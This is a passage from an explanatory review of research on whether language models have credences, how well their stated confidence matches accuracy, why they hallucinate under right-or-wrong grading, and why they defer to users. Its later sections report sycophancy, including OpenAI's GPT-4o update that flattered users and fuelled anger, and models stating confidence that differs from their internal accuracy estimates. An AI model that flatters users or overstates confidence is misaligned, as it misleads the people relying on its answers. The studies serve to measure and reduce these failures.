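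Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using the base and post-trained versions of 12 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The contrast ranked true statements above false ones with an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 for the two likelihoods separately. Asking the model whether the claim was true and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False" also gave 0.69. The contrastive scores were better calibrated on average, but their advantage over the next-best method came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where the contrast was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

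The formula also needs an assumption about what share of claims are true. Srey and colleagues assumed half, and when they tested the formula on sets far from evenly split between true and false claims, the average calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. They also divided the evidence by the number of tokens, which makes the result less like a real probability. For example, if a ten-token claim has E = 3 and true and false claims are equally common, the full formula gives 0.95, but dividing E by ten lowers the result to 0.57.

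Differences between languages are a further problem for reading these scores as credences. A credence that the Earth orbits the Sun should be the same whether the question is in English or Hindi, but the average AUROC was 0.78 in English and 0.58 in Hindi. Srey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give each Hindi statement the same value of E as its English translation, without labels showing which statements were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71. Training it to match both likelihoods separately produced almost no improvement. The model evidently contained relevant information that affected its scores in English but not in Hindi, which is hard to reconcile with a single credence for each proposition.

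### Whether the numbers are coherent

Another way to test whether numbers behave like credences is to check them against the laws of probability. Three of these matter most here:

1. A proposition and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
2. A conjunction is no more likely than either of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).
3. New information U changes the probability of a hypothesis H according to Bayes' rule: P(H | U) = P(U | H) P(H) / P(U).

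A model's predictions about text automatically obey the laws of probability, but only as predictions about text. The string "The Earth orbits the Sun or Sirius does" can't be more probable than its first five words, but the proposition it expresses is at least as likely to be true as "The Earth orbits the Sun", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Coherent token probabilities therefore don't guarantee coherent credences.

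Stated probabilities often break the first law. If only one answer can be right, the law implies that the probabilities of rival answers must add up to at most 1, so a model shouldn't give 0.8 to Canberra and 0.4 to Sydney. Jhang reports that Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found that when models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often add up to more than 1.

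The evidence on conjunctions is less direct. Truth probes can work on statements joined by "and", but a probe could classify every such statement correctly and still break the second law. For example, it could give 0.90 to "The Earth orbits the Sun" and 0.95 to "The Earth orbits the Sun and the Moon orbits the Earth".

Jhang describes a study of Bayes' rule in which Imran and colleagues (2025) read all the necessary probabilities from the token predictions of base models in five families. Their score for how closely each model followed the rule had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the model's size. This is good evidence that larger base models update more coherently, but a correlation can't show how closely any of them followed the rule.

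### How far new information moves a stated probability

Jhang tested how a single new sentence affects the probabilities that models state. The experiment covered 15 combinations of model and settings, including configurations of gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5. It used 240 pairs of a photo caption and a hypothesis about the scene, though most configurations received only 120 of them. Each pair came with one sentence that should make the hypothesis more likely and another that should make it less likely.

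Every question went to the model in a separate conversation, first without a new sentence and then with one. If p₀ is the initial probability, p_S the one after the strengthening sentence and p_W the one after the weakening sentence, the average movement in the right direction is

s = ½[(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½(p_S − p_W).

For all 15 configurations, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The average was 25 points for gpt-6.1-sol and 22 for claude-sonnet-5.5. Individual answers were less reliable. The probability from gpt-6.1-sol moved the right way 83% of the time and the wrong way 9% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. The probability from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, moved the right way 55% of the time and the wrong way 16% of the time. Some of the wrong moves may be due to the dataset, since its original checkers judged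 that about 9% of the weakening sentences actually strengthened the hypothesis.

Jhang also varied the words that introduced the new sentence. "Here is something else you learned" presents it as a fact, while "Someone said that" presents it as hearsay. The hearsay version reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction. A smaller movement is usually reasonable, because someone saying that a thing is true is weaker evidence than the fact itself, and how much weaker depends on the source.

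But hearsay also moved some answers the wrong way, which simple discounting wouldn't explain. In one case, the caption described two college football players in a game, and the new sentence said the players were all ten years old. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 95% to 0% when the sentence was given as a fact, but raised it to 99% when the sentence was given as something someone had said. The higher answer is a sensible response to an implausible rumour. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may also hint that the speaker doubts the claim.

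When the models were asked directly, about a quarter of the probabilities from gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5 were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%), as were 42% of those from OLMo-2-7B. Bayes' rule can never lower a credence of exactly 1, because if P(H) = 1, then P(U | H) = P(U) and the updated credence is also 1. Yet in one case Qwen3.5-4B's answer went from 100% to 0% after a single sentence, so its "100%" can't have been a literal credence of 1 that it then updated by Bayes' rule. It may have meant something closer to "almost certainly", as it often does when people say it.

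Jhang got fewer extreme answers by asking for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average. The share of extreme answers fell to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol and 5% for OLMo-2-7B. But OLMo-2-7B also became much less responsive to the new sentences, and its average movement fell from 20 points to 6. The average movement fell by only 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol, and claude-sonnet-5.5 showed no clear loss. A method that produces more moderate numbers therefore doesn't always produce numbers that reflect evidence better.

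None of this shows whether the models moved by the right *amount*, because the dataset labels only the direction. Bayes' rule can also be written as

P(H | U) / P(not H | U) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(U | H) / P(U | not H)].

If a sentence is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, it should raise a credence in the hypothesis from 50% to 75%, but from 90% only to about 96%. So an average movement of 25 points could be too large, too small or about right. Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models news stories relevant to forecasting questions and concluded that the models tended to update too little, but Jhang notes that the study did not directly compare how far the models and people moved.

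Researchers could judge the size by collecting people's probabilities for the same captions and sentences. Alternatively, they could ask each model how likely the new sentence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, and check whether its final answer follows from those numbers. A model could pass this second test and still be badly wrong about the world, because the test only checks whether its probabilities are consistent with each other.

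## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A single claim of 90% confidence is hard to check, because the answer is either right or wrong. But if a model claims 90% confidence in each of a thousand answers, anyone who knows the correct answers can check whether about 900 are right. This check works whether or not the model has credences.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

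ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

The Brier score treats each answer separately:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer at 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

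Neither measure isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, as they do for truth probes, and count a tie as half a correct ranking.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The table compares its scores with the scores it would get if it gave the same answers but stated different confidence levels.

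| Stated confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

Saying 65% every time gives perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the original numbers, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. The original numbers are too high for the first group, but they are higher for the answers that are more often right. Changing 90% to 70% keeps that ordering and gives the best Brier score of the three.

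Good calibration therefore doesn't require knowledge. A student who gives each option in a four-choice quiz a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows none of the answers. Calibration also varies with the set of questions, so a model may be well calibrated on trivia and overconfident about medicine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, and that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

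### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was an early and influential study of models' confidence in their own answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that a model's activations and its replies to questions about its own accuracy help predict whether it is right. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often those letters were right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training.

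The chat format may be partly responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Tests that let a model decline to answer provide some indirect evidence about these systems. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions from many fields. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. At launch in November 2025, only three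 frontier models had an index above 0. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) had the best accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrong, which implies an index of about −10.

Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis published standings in which Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

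These figures suggest that models now answer more questions correctly but decline to answer only slightly more often. Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 53% of questions, so an index of 13 means it was wrong on about 40% and declined about 7%. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% and declined about 9%. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis now labels the test version 1.1. Some of the wrong answers may also have been sensible guesses, since answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

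A low hallucination rate isn't necessarily impressive, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly everything. The lowest rate in the latest standings, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

### Why base models produce falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucination follows from the statistics of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. They divide the plausible texts a model might produce into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then describe a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to tell valid texts from errors. Half the examples are valid texts drawn as in training, and half are errors drawn at random from E.

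Any base model can do this task if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_iiv is the share of examples it misclassifies. If errors greatly outnumber valid texts and δ is small, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies examples.

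Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction q of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction r of the valid texts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with a total probability of at least q. If the model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in training, it produces texts from the rejected group about a fraction r of the time. Very few of these can be valid, because each valid text in that group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and together they have at most |V|/|E|. Most of them are therefore errors too. The model generates errors with a probability of about q + r, while the misclassification rate is (q + r)/2.

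The term δ, a narrow measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in training. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave these texts too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would reduce its prediction error.

How much a base model hallucinates then depends on how hard it is to classify outputs as valid or invalid. A model can recognise misspelled words it has never seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never come across a person's birthday can't tell it from the 364 wrong dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

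Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of missing facts from the number of rare ones. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data at all. A base model imitates text that states birthdays, so it will state one for these people too. They conclude that it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The model may remember the 200 rare birthdays perfectly well, since they are used only to estimate how many others it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had proved a similar result for a setting without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

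At the opposite extreme, "The Earth orbits the Sun" appears in so many texts that a large model will rarely get it wrong. Errors can also have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model, meaning one that can't perform the task even though the information is available.

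### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the missing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers optimise models for tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

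OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 per 100 questions.

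Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. At a threshold of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline.

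Many exams and earlier tests of hallucination have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question and the scheme applied to the main tests, such as those for coding, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing. Researchers can also vary the stated threshold, t, and check whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

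The case against right-or-wrong grading is mostly an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under the two kinds of grading. Grading still probably matters, because a developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to choose the one that guesses.

### Whether declining to answer solves the problem

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading makes hallucination worse, but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some of it anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The counterexample is valid, but such a system is too limited to replace ChatGPT. A model that attempts harder questions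 will sometimes be wrong, and the realistic aim is for it to decline the questions it is likely to get wrong.

This remedy is also consistent with their theorem. The theorem implies that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated as measured by δ, which concerns how often a model produces certain texts. An assistant that says "I don't know" much more often than its training text does can have a large δ, and the confidence it states when it does answer can still match its accuracy.

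More seriously, models make mistakes about facts they have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models then had to choose between the two names. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. In an everyday example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk", which would leave the car at home.

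Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to common associations in training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. Their experiments support this better than their mathematical argument does, because the argument assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. Kalai and colleagues' general inequality still applies to these errors, but the birthday argument doesn't explain them. A confidence threshold would prevent them only if a model were less confident when it followed a misleading association, and the error rates don't show whether it is.

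Any threshold also depends on accurate confidence. The model in the table is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Under a threshold of 0.75, it would answer all of those questions and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

Changing the reward during training helps with this, but only partly. In *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, a method by Damani and colleagues, the model states a confidence c with each answer and receives

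R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given answer, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, and its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

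Wang and colleagues trace this to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning begins. In the three small models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so these models had few chances to learn when a low number is right. Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result, which is 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.8 and its incorrect ones 0.3. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

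### A better estimate inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models often contain better information about their accuracy than they state. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times to estimate how likely it was to get that question right. They then trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted share had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

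Another linear probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked only for a rating. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer, so they were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it states.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still give similar scores on real data, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues compared. Miao and Ungar also compared directions based on differences between averages, and the result depended on the prompt. The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to 0.26 at one layer when Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply.

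Steering is a more practical test. For each mathematics question, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right. They then added a confidence vector to the activations, scaled so that the model's stated confidence would match the estimate. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4 to 7 times improvement, but the improvements in these figures range from about 3.4 to 10.6 times.

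This is good evidence that the activations contain usable information about accuracy, but weaker evidence that the model internally represents its answer as likely to be wrong and fails to report this. The probe learned from thousands of graded answers, and it may rely on features of difficult questions that the model never uses to estimate its accuracy. Someone who wants only a reliable percentage could also read it from the probe, without steering the model to state it.

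### Forecasting

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues run, keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in their training text, as they may have with an ordinary test. In 2022, language models did far worse than human experts when researchers tested them on tournament questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that models with further training for forecasting can now rival or surpass human forecasters on some prediction markets and open-ended questions.

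Forecasting is also a natural test of calibration, since a forecast is of little use without a reliable probability. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. It read news articles about each question, reasoned, and gave a short answer with a probability. Forecasts with an average probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with an average of 0.75 came true 44% of the time. But its probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated.

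A probe on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But both ranked right forecasts above wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. So the probe mostly corrected the scale of this model's probabilities, and a conversion table that turned 93% into 70% might have done nearly as well. In a separate test on competition mathematics, adjusting a model's stated confidence in this way gave a slightly lower ECE than a probe, 0.125 against 0.143. Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, did seem to contain information missing from its forecasts, since the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 and the stated probabilities had 0.69.

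Much of the forecasting model's success came from the articles. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the eventual answer appeared somewhere in the articles, for example as one of several candidates, and only 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that the model is better at choosing between possibilities it has read about than at thinking of new ones.

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning. Its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of questions, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. At least for this model, a long analysis before a forecast is little reason to trust the percentage it gives.

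## Agreeing with the user and updating on evidence

Much of the new information a model gets during a conversation comes from the user, and users are sometimes wrong. If an assistant says that the Earth orbits the Sun and the user replies that the Sun obviously orbits the Earth, the assistant should keep its answer. But if it says that a shop is open until six and the user replies that he is standing outside and the shop has closed, it should accept the correction. A model that always agreed with the user, or never did, would get one of these cases wrong.

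### Sycophancy, politeness and persuasion

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use "in-context updating" to mean any revision of an answer in light of information in the prompt or conversation. Factual sycophancy is a failure of this process in which a model moves toward a user's false claim more than the evidence warrants. They judge an update by the evidence available at the time, because the model isn't given the correct answer. By this standard, giving up a right answer because of a misprint in a good textbook is a reasonable mistake, while adopting a user's wild guess is a bad update even if the guess turns out to be right.

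Politeness is a matter of tone, so a reply can be polite without conceding anything, as in "It certainly looks that way from the ground, but the Earth orbits the Sun." Social sycophancy is excessive validation of a user's feelings, choices or moral views, such as assuring someone who has plainly wronged a friend that he did nothing wrong. Accuracy tests often miss it because there is no fact to check.

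### How far a user's claim should move a model

Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much deference is too much. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model has a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and the user says B. If the user is right 60% of the time on such questions, she will say B 60% of the time when B is true and 40% of the time when A is true. So

P(B | user says B) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.14.

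The model should become slightly less sure of A and keep its answer, so switching to B would be an error. If the claim comes from a source that is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives

P(B | source says B) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68,

and the model should switch. With two options, the break-even point is a source exactly as reliable as the model is confident, here 90%. A model that moved B to 0.45 on the word of the 60% user would also have moved much too far, but a count of changed answers would miss this because its answer would still be A.

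The number of options matters too. If there are ten, and the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, she will say B only about 4% of the time when A is true. Her claim then raises the probability of B to 0.60, which now justifies a switch. Real mistakes tend to cluster on tempting wrong answers, so a claim that one of those is correct is weaker evidence. A model that puts the probability that the Sun orbits the Earth at one in a million should raise it to only about 19 in a million when the 95% source says so.

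Nobody knows these numbers in an ordinary conversation, and Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging updates. Atwell and colleagues (2025), however, measured sycophancy as a departure from the rule. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this study found models move too far toward users' beliefs.

### Ratings that reward agreement

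The standard explanation of sycophancy is that post-training rewards it. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) did much of the early work on this. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma's study found that both people and the reward models trained on their preferences rate responses higher when they affirm the user. A model trained to earn high ratings will therefore learn to agree, even when the user has the facts wrong.

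The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model "aimed to please the user" by flattering, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company explains, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but it did well in trials with users and OpenAI launched it.

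OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake closely fits the standard account, since a signal of user approval gained weight and the model became more ingratiating, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The behaviour it describes is also mostly social sycophancy, so it doesn't show that the same process makes models accept false claims about physics.

### Users, professors and lookup tools

Shapira and colleagues think the standard account overemphasises the user. If a model adopts false claims to please the user, it should resist the same claims when they come from someone else. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly, added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and counted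 how often the tested model switched to that option.

The models received the same false claim from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool they called themselves. All of these sources swayed the models. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, though an unsupported claim from the user had more influence than one from a friend or stranger. The models also followed a source more often as the accuracy rate stated for it in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Most models followed the tool's answer almost as often when the user merely reported it as when they called the tool themselves.

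In another test, a professor and the user supported different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models switched to one of these answers, they chose the professor's more often, in many cases by a large margin. If they had mainly been agreeing with the user, they should have chosen the user's answer more often.

Models that resist users also tend to resist good sources. For this comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly and was then given the right answer as a suggestion. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. A test that measured only deference to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though Opus 5 also ignored most of the good advice.

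These averages don't show which model gets more answers right. On this mix of questions, a model that adopted every suggestion would be right half the time, and so would one that adopted none. A better measure is how well a model separates good support from bad. By that measure, the gap between source and user was 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and only 6 for Opus 5.

### Seeking approval or weighing a claim

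A model might still favor an answer the user would approve of when the user is going to read it. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in others that only a private grader would see it. In both cases the instructions said that only factual correctness counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way.

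This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions. To check, the researchers added a side task with options called RELAY and SAFE. RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. The best choice depended on who would see the answer, so the task could show whether the models used that information when it mattered. The researchers also asked the models directly who would receive the output.

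The audience test is good evidence that a model doesn't work out what the user would like to hear and then say it. But the test doesn't rule out that the model learned a habit of agreeing from approval ratings during training, because a habit can persist when there is no one to please.

The researchers then looked inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases per model in which it had given in to a user, and estimated how much each weight contributed to those responses. If ℓ is the model's loss on a response, which is high when the response is improbable, then setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly

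−w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive value means removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. Of the model's billions of weights, they excluded those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, removing the chosen weights reduced the share of answers that Llama changed from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's share from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Both models mostly kept their general abilities, including learning the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. But they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though no examples of such sources were used to choose the weights.

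The table shows the average change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the answer that the speaker asserts.

| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, user's wrong claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen, user's wrong claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen, reliable source's correct claim | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

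In Llama, the intervention meant to reduce sycophancy reduced useful corrections even more. When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated it with new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

The same figures allow a rough Bayesian check. A rise of 5.59 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 270. With two options, a shift this large is justified only if the user is right 99.6% of the time. With five options and evenly spread mistakes, the user would still have to be right about 98.5% of the time. Llama also gave a reliable source too little extra weight. A wrong claim from such a source raised the log-odds by 6.49, so it multiplied the odds by only about two and a half times as much as a user's bare opinion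 did. Token probabilities are not credences, so these numbers shouldn't be taken too literally, but they suggest that this small model barely distinguishes a reliable source from a user's bare opinion.

The models also changed their answers in response to sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which fits the updating account badly because these sentences express a wish and provide no evidence. Llama changed its answer 57.7% of the time, about as often as it did for a stated belief, and Qwen did so more often, 73.6% of the time. Approval-seeking would easily explain this, and so would a simpler process in which naming an option makes it more probable, whatever the sentence says about it. Pruning reduced these changes too, so wishes and stated beliefs seem to work partly through the same weights.

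The two accounts are compatible, because models may use one process to weigh all kinds of claims and ratings may have taught them to give users' statements too much weight. To separate the accounts, researchers could train two copies of one base model, rewarding agreement with users in only one. If approval is the main cause, that copy should become more deferential to users but not to textbooks. If updating is a single process, it should become more deferential to both. Researchers could also test the base model on the same claims before any training on ratings, and add a control sentence that mentions option B without endorsing it. The evidence so far supports Shapira and colleagues' account of what happens during a conversation more than their account of how models came to be this way.

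### "We think the answer is..."

The wording of a claim can matter as much as its source. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on 42,608 short factual questions. They asked each question alone, then with a right or wrong suggestion worded in 21 ways that varied features such as the user's confidence, expertise and authority.

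The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. An outside expert's opinion had the next largest effect, cutting accuracy by 0.16. An opinion the user was unsure about had the smallest effect.

It isn't clear that the "we" result is sycophancy. Read literally, the question is about what the group thinks, which the user has just stated. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do *you* think the answer is?" This version can have cut accuracy by at most 0.16, because that was the drop for the outside expert, the second largest. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from the wording of the question rather than from solidarity with the user.

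Users' claims of expertise made very little difference. Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 between users who called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts. This is odd if the models are updating on evidence, because an expert's opinion is better evidence than a layperson's. The models might reasonably discount claims of expertise that they can't verify, but they also couldn't verify claims of expertise in other subjects.

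Models can also treat bad arguments as evidence. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Qwen abandoned a right answer 38% of the time when the user simply pushed back, and 72% of the time when the user added an empty reason, such as claiming that the wording ruled out the other choices. Llama abandoned its right answer nearly every time in both cases.

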